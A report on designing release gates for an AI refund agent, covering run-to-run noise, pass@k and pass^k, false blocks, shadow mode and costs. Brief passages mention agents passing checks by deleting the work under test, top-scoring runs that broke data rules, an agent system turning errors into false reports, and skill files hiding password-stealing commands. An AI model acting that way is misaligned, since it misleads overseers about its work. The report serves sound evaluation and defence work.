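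Explanations help developers more than they improve the check's accuracy. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) compared language models that gave only a verdict on a program with models that also had to explain the verdict and suggest a fix. The first group wrongly accepted 1.0 percent of buggy programs and the second 0.8 percent, so the extra work barely improved detection. But when the models correctly rejected a program, the explanation nearly always identified the fault. Asking for a fix as well as an explanation raised wrong rejections from 14 to 16 percent of the programs audited for wrong rejections.

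A high fix rate doesn't prove that a check is good. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that a developer can apply a suggested edit or close a discussion without repairing the fault. The measure also favours easy repairs. Luo and colleagues note that developers usually remove a password from code when a tool tells them to, but often leave a weak encryption method in place because other programs depend on it. They may replace it later or choose a better method in their next project.

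Developers at Amazon seem to have learned in this way. One rule flagged code that opened files without closing them. Of 246 developers who received this warning, 142 fixed the problem before merging. Sixty-two of the 246 later wrote similar code, and 48 of those got it right without a warning. As people learned, the remaining warnings went increasingly to developers who disagreed with the rule, and the fix rates for all five rules in the study settled at around 20 percent. A falling fix rate can therefore be a sign that a check is working, although the study had no comparison group and some of the 48 might have written correct code anyway.

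### Applying this to a slow agent evaluation

Suppose the shop's evaluation takes three hours to run 50 scenarios and then reports only a score of 88 against a threshold of 90. By then, the developer who shortened the prompt has moved on to something else, and can't tell from the score whether the agent skipped the consent question or the simulated customer crashed.

If the scenarios run one after another, each takes 3.6 minutes, so five refund scenarios would take 18 minutes, within Infer's target. The shop could run those five during review and all 50 overnight. It would still need the full run because editing one part of a prompt can change how the agent behaves elsewhere. It could also run many scenarios at once if it pays for the capacity.

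If the nightly run tests a whole day's merges together, nobody knows whose change lowered the score. The team would need to test the changes separately, at least after a failure, and tell the developer whose change caused it. Some failures won't come from any developer's change, for instance when the supplier updates the model. A named person needs to handle those, like Facebook's on-call security engineer.

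Reporting only new problems is harder when testing an agent than it was for Infer. The shop has to run the evaluation with both the old and the new prompt, then list the scenarios that passed before and fail now. Since the agent can fail a scenario by chance, if the shop ran each prompt only once, it would mistake some old problems for new ones, which was one of the faults of FindBugs.

A message like Meta's could replace the score: "With the old prompt, the agent asked before paying. Now it doesn't. Is that intended?" The message could also show the developer the relevant lines of the transcript and the sentence missing from the prompt, so that the fix is obvious. A question like this works well when the developer has the authority to decide. If the shop requires consent for every refund, answering "yes" should not be enough to let the change through.

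The shop also has to fix existing failures before it lets the consent check block releases. If the live agent already skips the consent question in some conversations, the check will stop a developer who has only reworded the greeting. Google could make most of its repairs with mechanical edits, but at the shop, every wording that fixes the consent problem may cause another scenario to fail. The shop could then list the remaining failures as known and block only new ones. Until those failures are fixed, some customers will get refunds they didn't agree to, so someone has to be responsible for the list and set a deadline for fixing everything on it.

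## Random variation in agent evaluations

If the shop runs its refund agent twice with the same prompt, model and scenarios, it will probably get two different scores. Its list of known failures will change too, because some scenarios pass in one run and fail in the next. To interpret a failed evaluation, a team needs to know how much the score varies between identical runs.

### Why the same agent passes one run and fails the next

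A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks an unlikely token. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely one, but two runs still differ in practice, partly because servers handle requests in varying batches. This changes how the servers round numbers, which can change which of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities is picked.

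*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) shows how a one-token difference can change whether an agent succeeds. In two runs at temperature 0, the same model had to add a function to Django, a toolkit for building websites. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then the model wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class" in one run and "Let me check the Django source code" in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task. A small change of wording often makes no difference in a chatbot's answer, but it can change an agent's outcome because the agent acts on what it has written and continues from the result.

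Setting the temperature to 0 delays this divergence but does not prevent it. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores varied at least as much at temperature 0 as at normal settings. Lowering the temperature can also change the agent's ability. One agent solved 31.4 percent of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4 percent at 0. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) therefore advises against lowering the temperature for a test unless the released agent will also use the lower setting.

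Scores also vary with the environment in which the agent runs. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one model on the same command-line tasks under six different limits on memory and processing power. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Fewer crashes explain only part of the gain. Moderately looser limits cut crashes by more than half but barely changed the score, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. With still more memory, the agent could use memory-intensive methods that had been impossible before, which made the test easier. Anthropic has also noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because models respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it has not measured the effect.

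Model graders add variation of their own. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), GPT-4.1 judged the same pairs of answers to 500 prompts twice, at temperature 0. The result (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2 percent of prompts, but the changes mostly cancelled out, and the total score moved by about one point. Many of these comparisons were presumably close. A grader that only has to find whether the customer said yes should give more consistent results, but one that scores empathy may not.

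Running a grader several times and taking the majority verdict reduces this kind of noise, but it doesn't remove the grader's consistent preferences. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that model judges agreed with themselves 86 percent of the time and with one another only 76 percent. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare agents built on those same two models. The judges picked different winners in 23 percent of comparisons, and in most of these each judge picked the agent from its own model family. A team's scores may therefore shift when it replaces its grading model, even if the agent hasn't changed.

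### How much the results vary

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models in two agent programs at two temperatures, which made 12 set-ups. They ran each set-up ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems scored by ordinary tests, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A team that runs the benchmark once before a change and once after could easily mistake a difference of that size for an improvement or a regression.

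An agent's score varies less from run to run than it would if every task were equally uncertain. Many tasks are so easy or so hard for the agent that it gets the same result nearly every time, and the rest produce most of the variation. For an agent that solves 31.4 percent of 500 tasks, the measured standard deviation (the typical distance of a run from the average) was 1.0 percentage points. It would have been 2.1 points if the agent had an independent 31.4 percent chance of solving each task.

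Podivilov and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested one agent in 16 coding scenarios, each with a neutral and a rude simulated user. They ran each of the 32 combinations five times and scored the results with programs and model judges. The agent's overall quality index had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100. But on the program-scored checks, 15 combinations passed every time, one failed every time, and 16 gave mixed results. The researchers chose a mid-range model because they expected it to show such variation, so a stronger one might be steadier. But five runs miss some instability, since a scenario with a 95 percent pass rate has about a 77 percent chance of passing all five.

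Agents built on newer models still get different results when they repeat a task. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) compared five runs per task for agents built on models including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Depending on the agent, between 27 and 42 percent of 66 command-line tasks passed on some runs and failed on others. The researchers excluded infrastructure failures, so crashed servers should not explain much of this variation.

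They also report that a recorded pass was usually the agent's better run. Chance alone would produce this. Among the tasks an agent passed the first time, some will be lucky passes, so its average on those tasks can only stay the same or fall in later runs. A team that releases an agent after an unusually good score and then tests it again will see the same effect.

The measured rate of instability also varies. On a different set of professional tasks, Sediqin and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's results changed between pass, partial credit and fail on 25 percent of 87 tasks. When they repeated the test on 50 of those tasks, the results changed on 46 percent. A team that marks scenarios as reliable after five runs will probably have to revise its list.

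*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, September 2026) is the most intensive study of identical runs. All 584 runs used one task, in which a coding agent improves a program that predicts late flights. In the main part of the study, the researchers ran six pairings of an agent program with a model 52 times each. Scores measured how often the prediction program ranked a late flight as more likely to be late than a punctual one. Scores from the same pairing typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the averages of the best and worst pairings differed by only 0.0095. When the researchers compared two pairings that used the same model, with three runs of each, the weaker one scored higher 28 to 44 percent of the time.

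The number of runs a team needs depends on the size of the difference it wants to detect. These pairings were of similar quality, so the result doesn't mean that three runs are always useless. Every run that followed the task's rules improved on the starting program, and a few runs would have been enough to show this improvement.

### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Researchers use three measures to describe an agent that doesn't always get the same result:

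- pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds.
- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed.

If an agent made m attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate the last two as follows, then average over all tasks:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. Suppose the refund agent asks for consent in 7 of 10 trials. Its pass@1 is 70 percent. Of the 120 ways to choose three of the ten trials, one contains only failures, so pass@3 is 99 percent. Another 35 contain only successes, so pass^3 is 29 percent.

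Published results show similar gaps. The first two rows below are from Bjarnason and colleagues, and the last is calculated from Podivilov and colleagues' reported counts.

| Agent's model | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, on SWE-bench Verified | 34% | 53% | 16% |
| Devstral-2, on SWE-bench Verified | 64% | 76% | 49% |
| GLM-5.1, on AgentLens | 73% | 97% | 47% |

The tests differ, so the table can't be used to rank GLM-5.1 against the others. But it shows that an agent can have a higher pass@1 than another and a slightly lower pass^5. A team also can't calculate pass^5 from the average score alone. If Devstral-2 had the same 63.5 percent chance of passing each task, it would pass only 10 percent of them five times in a row. It passed 49 percent because its failures were concentrated in particular tasks.

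pass@k suits work that someone can check before using it. In the flight study, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated the effect of making three attempts, discarding any that broke the rules and keeping the one that scored best on test data. This improved the typical result by 0.0081, nearly as much as the 0.0091 gained by switching to a larger model. The shop can't do this with refunds, because each attempt is a conversation with a real customer and the money has gone by the time anyone compares them.

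A safety requirement therefore needs pass^k, which Anthropic also recommends for customer-facing agents whose users expect the same behaviour every time. The shop still has to choose k. Jarmak suggests basing the choice on the consequences of one failure, the variation in earlier runs and the budget. Jarmak also points out that with a larger k, a grading error is more likely to block a release.

### A gate with 100 scenarios

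Suppose the shop expands its evaluation to 100 scenarios and requires 95 passes. One version of the agent has a true pass rate of 96 percent, which the shop would accept, and another has a true pass rate of 92 percent, which it would not. If the scenarios pass or fail independently, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, and the gate blocks the acceptable version about 21 percent of the time and passes the unacceptable one about 18 percent of the time.

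If the team may run the evaluation up to three times and release after any pass, it is in effect applying pass@k to the whole gate. The worse agent fails all three runs with a probability of 0.82 × 0.82 × 0.82, or 55 percent, so it is released about 45 percent of the time. With ten attempts, that rises to 86 percent.

A developer can get another evaluation without using the rerun button by changing a comma in the prompt, which creates a new version. If the change doesn't affect the agent, the new evaluation is effectively a rerun, but the records show a failed version followed by a corrected one.

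Choosing the best of several scores can also favour misconduct. In the flight study, ten of the 312 runs in the main comparison broke the task's data rules, and those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs.

The table compares other rules the shop could use. It assumes independent scenarios throughout.

| Rule | Blocks the 96% agent | Passes the 92% agent | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, at least 95 of 100 | 21% | 18% | 100 |
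| Up to three runs, any pass counts | 1% | 45% | 100 to 300 |
| After a failure, two more runs must both pass | 8% | 21% | 100 to 300 |
| One larger run, at least 285 of 300 | 15% | 3% | 300 |
| One larger run, at least 282 of 300 | 3% | 12% | 300 |
| One larger run, at least 950 of 1,000 | 5% | under 0.1% | 1,000 |

The third rule is a good compromise for a team that can't do a larger run every time. It cuts false blocks by more than half and raises false passes only from 18 to 21 percent, because a weak agent seldom passes twice in a row. It works only if the team adopts it before seeing any results and applies it to every release. Jarmak similarly advises recording the promotion rule before the first comparison.

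Tripling the sample to 300 mostly reduces false passes. The worse agent is three points below the 95 percent line, but the better one is only one point above it and still fails fairly often. Lowering the line to 94 percent, or 282 of 300, puts it midway between the two agents. False passes and false failures are then both less likely than with a single run of 100.

The independence assumption probably exaggerates how much results on a fixed set of scenarios vary between runs. Suppose instead that the 96 percent agent always passes 92 scenarios and has an even chance on the other eight, while the 92 percent agent always passes 84 and has an even chance on the other 16. A single run would block the better agent 14 percent of the time and pass the worse one 11 percent of the time. With three attempts, the worse agent's chance of passing at least once would still rise to 28 percent. The shop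 can find out which case is closer to its own by running the current agent several times and counting how often each scenario's result changes.

### Comparing a new version with the old one

A team often wants to know whether a change made the agent worse, which a fixed threshold can't show. The usual approximation for the number of runs it needs is:

runs of each version = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

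With that many runs, a team will detect a real difference of the chosen size about 80 percent of the time. When there is no difference, it will report one about 5 percent of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median standard deviation of 1.5 points, so a team would need about 9 runs of each version to detect a 2-point change. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs, so detecting a 1-point change would take about 36. Each run covers all 500 tasks, which brings the total to 18,000 attempts per version.

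The shop would need about 560 conversations with each version to detect a fall from 96 to 92 percent if the two sets of results were unrelated. It can reduce this number with a paired comparison, which runs both versions on the same scenarios and looks at the ones whose results differ. A scenario that both versions pass or both fail gives no evidence about which is better. In the best case, the new version fails every scenario the old one failed plus some more, and the shop needs only about 190 conversations with each. If failures occur at random regardless of the scenario, pairing does not reduce the number of conversations needed.

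McNemar's test, the standard test for paired passes and failures, checks whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would explain. Suppose the old prompt passed 96 of 100 scenarios and the new one passes 92, with four new failures and no new passes. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all four would go the same way one time in eight, so the result is weak evidence of a regression. Reaching the usual 5 percent standard would take six new failures and no new passes. The shop can still read the four failed transcripts and run those scenarios ten more times with each prompt, for a total of 80 conversations. It should judge those scenarios on the new runs alone, because it selected them for having failed.

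*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies McNemar's test to whether an agent solved a task on every run. This suits a safety check better than comparing single runs, because a scenario that drops from five passes in five runs to four counts as a regression.

Jarmak describes a result that changed when the runs were repeated. One set-up of a coding agent led another by 0.054 on a group of five tasks, including a lead of 0.300 on one task. After three runs of each set-up, the lead fell to 0.0035 overall and to zero on that task. Most of the original difference came from an unusually low score for the other set-up.

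Both versions also have to run under the same conditions. Last month's stored score is a poor baseline if the supplier has since updated the model or the test server has less memory. Podivilov and colleagues compare their agent with a scheduled reference run, and in one case the comparison triggered an alert that exposed a crash that had barely affected the agent's final answers. The alert had a p-value of 0.089, meaning that chance would produce a difference that large about 9 percent of the time. That threshold may be reasonable for an alert that prompts an investigation, but a check that used it to block releases would stop many acceptable changes.

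### What the extra runs cost

At 3.6 minutes per conversation, running 100 scenarios one after another takes six hours, and running 1,000 takes two and a half days. Running 20 at a time reduces the larger test to three hours, but the model's output costs the same.

*AgentAssay* estimates that detecting a 10-point fall in one scenario takes about 100 trials, so a suite of 50 scenarios needs 5,000. At $5 to $15 for each complex run, one check would cost $25,000 to $75,000. A team that needs only an overall score, rather than a separate verdict on every scenario, can use far fewer trials. The price of a trial also varies widely. The paper's own experiments used 7,605 trials and cost $227, or about three cents each. At that price, the shop could run 1,000 conversations for about $30.

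Sequential testing can reduce the number of trials. The team sets thresholds for passing and failing in advance, checks the results as they arrive and stops once the evidence reaches either one. *AgentAssay* reports that this cut trials by 78 percent in its experiments. Rerunning until the agent passes also stops early, but only on a favourable result, so it produces many false passes.

### Why a clean result says little about rare harm

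A run of 100 conversations will usually miss a failure, such as an unauthorised payment, that occurs once in 1,000. If an agent completes n conversations without a failure, developers can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 3 ÷ n. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 3 ÷ n would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing all n conversations without a failure. The last column shows how many failures the shop's agent would have each month at the highest rate not ruled out, if it handled 10,000 refund conversations a month.

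| Conversations without a failure | Highest failure rate still allowed | Time, one after another | Unauthorised payments a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 6 hours | 300 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 2.5 days | 30 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 7.5 days | 10 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 75 days | 1 |

These limits hold only if the team counts every conversation. If one fails, the team needs about 4,700 conversations in total, instead of 3,000, to support the same claim that fewer than one in 1,000 fail. The calculation no longer applies if the team discards the run with the failure and reports a later run without one.

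The test conversations must also resemble real customer conversations. Running 30 scenarios 100 times each produces 3,000 conversations, but it measures how reliably the agent handles those 30 situations. If no scenario includes a customer asking for a refund to someone else's card, the results provide little evidence of how the agent would handle that request.

The shop can find some rare failures with fewer conversations by testing the situations where it expects them. Suppose one conversation in 100 involves an expired card, and the agent pays without consent in a tenth of those. That is one failure per 1,000 conversations overall, which a random sample of 100 would usually miss. Thirty conversations that all involve an expired card would have a 96 percent chance of exposing it. But someone has to suspect expired cards first, and the test won't reveal failures whose causes nobody thought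 to include.

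## Deciding which checks should block a release

If the shop added thirty conversations about expired cards to its evaluation, along with others about tone, speed and the agent's choice of tools, and made each one a blocking check, each would add false blocks. A check should block releases only if the ones it fails turn out worse than the ones it passes, and even a technically correct check may not meet that condition. For example, a check on the format of the agent's log entries could be right every time, but if versions with badly formatted logs serve customers as well as other versions do, blocking them doesn't protect anyone.

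### Measuring whether a check separates bad releases from good ones

To find out, a team takes a set of past releases and labels each one good or bad according to what happened afterwards. It then counts how many in each group the check flagged. The true-positive rate is the share of bad releases that the check flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of good ones. The difference between them is called J:

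J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

J is 1 for a check that flags every bad release and no good ones. It is 0 if the check flags good and bad releases at the same rate, whether it flags nearly everything or nothing, and negative if the check flags good releases at a higher rate than bad ones.

Xu (2026), in *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite*, applied this test to 13 checks on an agent that builds interactive programs from users' written requests. Static checks read a program's code, while runtime checks load the program in a browser and observe or test it. Separately, a model looks at each build (one finished version of a program) and scores it. Xu called a build broken if this model rejected it or a user reported that it didn't work. An acceptable build had passed the model, gone live and drawn no complaint. The runtime checks covered 550 builds and the static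 checks 350. These are six of the 13 results:

| Check | Broken builds flagged | Acceptable builds flagged | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| script-error | 63 of 235 (27%) | 15 of 315 (5%) | 0.22 |
| engine-metadata | 57 of 175 (33%) | 28 of 175 (16%) | 0.17 |
| version-pinning | 29 of 175 (17%) | 15 of 175 (9%) | 0.08 |
| editable-schema | 174 of 175 (99%) | 175 of 175 (100%) | −0.01 |
| interaction-smoke | 50 of 235 (21%) | 73 of 315 (23%) | −0.02 |
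| blank-frame A | 0 of 235 | 0 of 315 | 0 |

Even if none of the 13 checks works, testing each at the usual 5 percent standard has about an even chance of producing at least one false discovery. Xu therefore applied a stricter standard, and only script-error and engine-metadata met it. Version-pinning and one other check showed weaker signs of a difference but did not meet the stricter standard. The remaining nine showed no detectable difference, and three of those never flagged a build. Editable-schema, by contrast, would have stopped all but one of the 350 builds if it had been used as a blocking check.

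These numbers come from one service over a short period, and Xu used a convenience sample of builds. The labels are only a proxy for whether a build worked. They depend partly on the scoring model, so a check that makes the same mistakes as the model will look better than it is, and some users with a broken program won't complain. The results give other teams a strong reason to test their own checks, but their records may be much better or worse than two out of 13.

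J can also understate the value of a safety check that looks for one rare fault. Suppose one bad release in 100 is bad because the agent skips the consent question. A consent check that never made a mistake would flag about two of 235 bad releases and no good ones. Its J would be about 0.01, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. The shop would instead have to test whether the check flags versions that skip the consent question. If the shop has too few of those versions, it can create some by deleting the consent line from the prompt.

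### Checks that pass everything

Xu had labels for one specific fault, blank screens, which users complain about directly and which two of the runtime checks were supposed to detect. People looked at screenshots of 239 builds and judged 90 blank. The detector flagged none of the 90. It sampled scattered points on the screen and reported a blank only if they all had nearly the same colour. Adjusting the threshold would not have fixed the detector, because it roughly measures overall brightness, which hardly separates blank screens from the others. The best brightness threshold caught 84 percent of the blank screens but also flagged 66 percent of the others.

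Other checks passed broken builds without running. The pipeline skipped most runtime checks when it classed a build as unsafe to test, and it recorded each skip as a pass. Across four sets of builds, which may overlap, this happened to 144 of 895 broken builds (16 percent) and one of 972 acceptable ones. A check that needed a working program could therefore catch at most about 84 percent of broken builds, however well designed it was. Script-error ran on every build because it observes the program as it loads, and it was the only runtime check that met Xu's standard. The shop would create the same problem if its evaluation discarded every conversation in which the agent crashed the simulated payment service.

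Xu recommends recording whether each check flagged the build, ran without flagging it, or did not run. Common tools make this difficult. According to GitHub's *Status checks*, a job skipped by a condition inside a workflow reports "Success", so the result doesn't show that it never ran. But if a filter skips the whole workflow, for instance because only text files changed, the required check stays pending and blocks the merge, according to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*. A rule that ignores text files could therefore hold up the shop's shortened prompt or let it through untested, depending on whether the developer wrote the rule as a workflow filter or a job condition.

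CircleCI, another CI service, had planned to report skipped jobs as successes, but announced in *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* that it would report nothing for them instead, so that a required check has to run before anyone can merge. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) applies a similar principle to evaluations, where missing evidence can be a reason to send a release to a person, but never a reason to approve it. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) blocks the release when evidence is missing.

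A check may also run and still pass when the work it should test is missing. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports 47 checks in its own catalogue of agent tasks that an agent could satisfy by deleting the thing under test. All 47 had passed code review. One was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for citations that resembled those on its reference list, so it never examined an invented case from an unfamiliar series of law reports.

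After repairing the checks, Bhardwaj and colleagues tried them on 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work. The checks caught every one, but the damage was of the same kinds that had guided the repairs. When the researchers damaged the work in new ways, the same checks passed 23.3 percent of it. The shop should likewise keep some faulty prompts away from whoever writes the consent check, and use them only to test it.

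### False alarms when bad releases are rare

J doesn't depend on how many releases are bad, so it is easy to compare between samples, but the share of a check's failures that are genuine does depend on this. By design, 43 percent of the builds in Xu's runtime sample were broken. If only 10 percent were broken, then in every 1,000 builds, script-error, the best check in the suite, would flag 27 of the 100 broken ones and 43 of the 900 acceptable ones, so most of its alarms would be false.

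A narrower version of script-error flags only errors that the program fails to handle. It flagged 39 of the 235 broken builds but only one of the 315 acceptable ones. Its J is lower, at 0.16, but in the same 1,000 builds it would flag about 17 broken ones and three acceptable ones. That makes it much better suited to blocking releases. However, its false-positive rate is estimated from a single false alarm and could be as high as 1.8 percent, in which case about half of the builds it flagged would be acceptable.

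J favours the full version because it implicitly assumes how much worse a missed failure is than a false block, as *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* explains. If a share p of releases is bad, picking the check with the highest J assumes that a missed failure does (1 − p) ÷ p times as much harm as a false block, or nine times as much when p is 10 percent. On Xu's figures, the full version is better only if a missed failure does more than about four times as much harm. A team that thinks the ratio is below about four could let only the narrow version block releases and keep the rest of script-error advisory.

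Wrong blocks are a bigger problem when bad cases are extremely rare. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a system in which an agent may propose that a task is complete, but a separate verifier decides whether to accept it. A second checker ran alongside the verifier without the power to block. Of 2,044 cases, it classified 1,526 as safe and would have blocked the other 518, but only two of those blocks would have been correct.

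Taken at face value, those counts give the second checker a J of about 0.75, more than three times the best in Xu's study, because it caught both bad cases and flagged only a quarter of the rest. It also agreed with the final outcome 98.58 percent of the time, but that figure covers only the 1,548 cases with a comparable outcome. The checker disagreed with the outcome in just 22 of those cases, so the figure must exclude most of its 516 wrong blocks. As a blocking check, it would have stopped a quarter of the work, with 258 wrong blocks for every correct one. Nguyen and Tran kept it advisory. The false blocks were reason enough to do so, even though two bad cases are too few to measure how well it detects bad cases, and most of the system's recorded completions came from tests, not real work.

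Tools with the same purpose can have very different false-block rates, and detectors of malicious files are an example. Coding agents can download skill files, which are written instructions for a particular kind of task, and an attacker can hide a password-stealing command in one. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared its own detector with two others on 1,500 harmless files and 150 malicious ones.

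| Detector | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files caught | J | Harmless files flagged as high or critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawVet | 756 (50%) | 134 (89%) | 0.39 | 296 |
| SkillScanner | 261 (17%) | 71 (47%) | 0.30 | 19 |
| SkillScanner with a language model | 11 (0.7%) | 27 (18%) | 0.17 | 11 |
| SkillGate | 17 (1.1%) | 115 (77%) | 0.76 | 3 |

ClawVet catches the most malicious files, but using it as a blocking check would also block half of all harmless downloads. SkillScanner with a language model has the fewest false alarms because it flags very little. Similarly, blocking only on severe findings cuts plain SkillScanner's false blocks from 261 to 19, but it also reduces the number of malicious files caught from 71 to 10.

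SkillGate does best overall, but its makers ran the comparison and used hand-written attacks, which may be easier to recognise than real ones. Its false alarms also ranged from seven to 24 between runs. If only 1 percent of files were malicious, instead of the 9 percent in the test, about 41 percent of SkillGate's warnings would be right, compared with 2 percent of ClawVet's. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tested tools that look for invented citations in academic papers, also found that most warnings are wrong when the problem is rare. With 2 percent of citations invented, about 16 percent of the best independent tool's warnings were right.

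### Running a check before it can block

A team can measure a check's false alarms before they hold up any releases by running it in shadow mode, where it evaluates real releases but can't block them. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway that introduces new controls this way, and Chromium runs experimental jobs on a share of changes without letting the results affect whether a change can merge. Because the releases that the check would have stopped still go out, the team also learns whether they were really bad, which is hard to find out once the check starts blocking.

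*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) gives a full account of one checker's trial. Wu, an independent researcher, runs an agent system that sometimes turned its own errors into plausible but false reports. In one case, it turned a captured error page into an analysis of a "platform crisis". Wu built a checker to detect such reports. During the trial, its findings appeared in a separate section of a daily summary. After promotion, they would lower quality scores and alert a person. The checker never blocked a release, but promoting it raised the same question as making a check block releases, which is when to trust it.

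Wu wrote down three conditions for promotion before reading the trial data:

- No false alarm that would keep recurring was still unrepaired.
- The checker had caught something genuine, or had stayed silent throughout.
- It cost almost nothing to run on days without findings.

On its first run, just before the official trial period, the checker wrongly flagged repeated star ratings as filler text. About ten sources used such ratings, so the false alarm would have recurred every day. Wu fixed it that day. The checker flagged nothing in the next 26 days, or in the 12 days of results after Wu promoted it. Wu had promised in advance not to present a lack of warnings as success, so he reported the checker's precision (the share of its warnings that were right) as undefined rather than 100 percent.

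A broken detector could meet the second condition by never raising an alarm, as Xu's blank-screen detector would have done. Wu guarded against this by testing the checker on six examples from past incidents. It caught all six, and missed each one when Wu switched off the rule responsible. It also missed all four examples of new kinds of failure. Wu had good reason to use it against known problems, but a team should require a safety check to catch at least one real or planted failure before letting it block a release. A checker that raises a false alarm about once every nine days could also go 26 days without one.

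Preparations for the promotion revealed that the program that started the checker never loaded the file containing the setting, so the checker would have stayed in trial mode. After Wu fixed that, another fault made findings arrive too late to change the scores on the first day, although the report showed them as counted. A team can catch both problems by submitting a release that should fail and checking whether it is blocked.

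Mozilla's *Sheriffing/Job Visibility Policy* sorts test jobs into tiers that determine how staff respond to failures. When a top-tier job fails, staff remove the change or stop further merges until they find the cause. A second-tier failure leads to a bug report, with a fix expected within two business days, and third-tier results are hidden by default. A top-tier job needs an active owner, readable logs and a random failure rate of at most 5 percent at first, ideally falling below 1 percent. Mozilla limits the failure rate because a high one "permanently affects developers' willingness to believe any future failures", even after someone repairs the job. This is a judgement from experience, and the policy gives no measurements to support it.

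Mozilla usually asks for at least ten repeat runs of a new job. Ten runs can expose a very unreliable job, but one that fails at random 20 percent of the time still has an 11 percent chance of passing all ten. The shop would need about 150 good versions in a row without a false block to show with 95 percent confidence that its consent check wrongly blocks fewer than 2 percent of good versions. At ten releases a week, that would take 15 weeks, but the shop could finish sooner by running the check on older versions it knows were good.

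Before starting, the shop could write down that the consent check will block releases once it has caught every planted fault, stayed within the 2 percent limit on false blocks and returned a result for every version, including those that crash. Someone must also have agreed to maintain it. The shop could also write down when the check will stop blocking releases, for instance if false blocks exceed the limit for a month or nobody replaces a maintainer who leaves. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), which proposes similar stages for giving agents more freedom, recommends recording override rates, incidents and how stable results are across teams, but leaves the thresholds to each organisation.

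Teams also have to decide when a working check isn't worth running. Chromium's *CQ*, a guide to the project's merge queue, says that a test configuration that fails only once every couple of weeks is probably not worth adding, because running it on every change uses so much computing power. This rule makes sense for ordinary faults, which the team can find and fix after the merge, but applying it to safety checks would remove protection against the rarest disasters.

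### When frequent false blocks are worth the cost

If one bad release could ruin a company or kill someone, a team may reasonably accept hundreds of false blocks to prevent it. In hindsight, people often forgive false alarms more readily than missed disasters. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* notes that the 1976–77 evacuation around the La Soufrière volcano later seemed justified even though the feared eruption never happened, while failures to warn before other eruptions drew lasting criticism.

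Let p be the share of releases that would cause the harm, L the loss if one of them goes out, and C the cost of a false block. Blocking pays if:

p × true-positive rate × L > (1 − p) × false-positive rate × C

If 10 percent of builds are broken, Xu's script-error check is worth using to block releases whenever a broken build does more than 1.6 times as much harm as a false block. So a check can be worth using even when most of its alarms are false.

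The decision is closer for SkillGate, which first searches files for suspicious patterns. This search flags 135 of the 150 malicious files and 406 of the 1,500 harmless ones. A language model then reviews the flagged files, which removes 389 false alarms but lets 20 more malicious files through. Yang and colleagues call this trade strongly favourable. On their test files, it is favourable only if a missed attack does less than about 19 times as much harm as a false block, and stolen company passwords could easily do more harm than that. If 1 percent of files were malicious, the limit would rise to about 190 times.

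Suppose one in 1,000 of the shop's releases would let the agent send refunds to strangers, which would cost $1 million, and each false block costs $500 in staff time and delay. The shop can choose between a sensitive check that catches 80 percent of these bad releases and wrongly blocks 10 percent of good ones, and a selective one that catches 50 percent and wrongly blocks 0.5 percent. The figures below are averages per 1,000 releases.

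| Check and response | Loss prevented | Cost of false blocks | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive, developers investigate every failure | $800,000 | $50,000 | $750,000 |
| Selective, developers investigate every failure | $500,000 | $2,500 | $497,500 |
| Sensitive, developers dismiss 90% of failures | $80,000 | $5,000 | $75,000 |
| Selective, developers dismiss 20% of failures | $400,000 | $2,000 | $398,000 |

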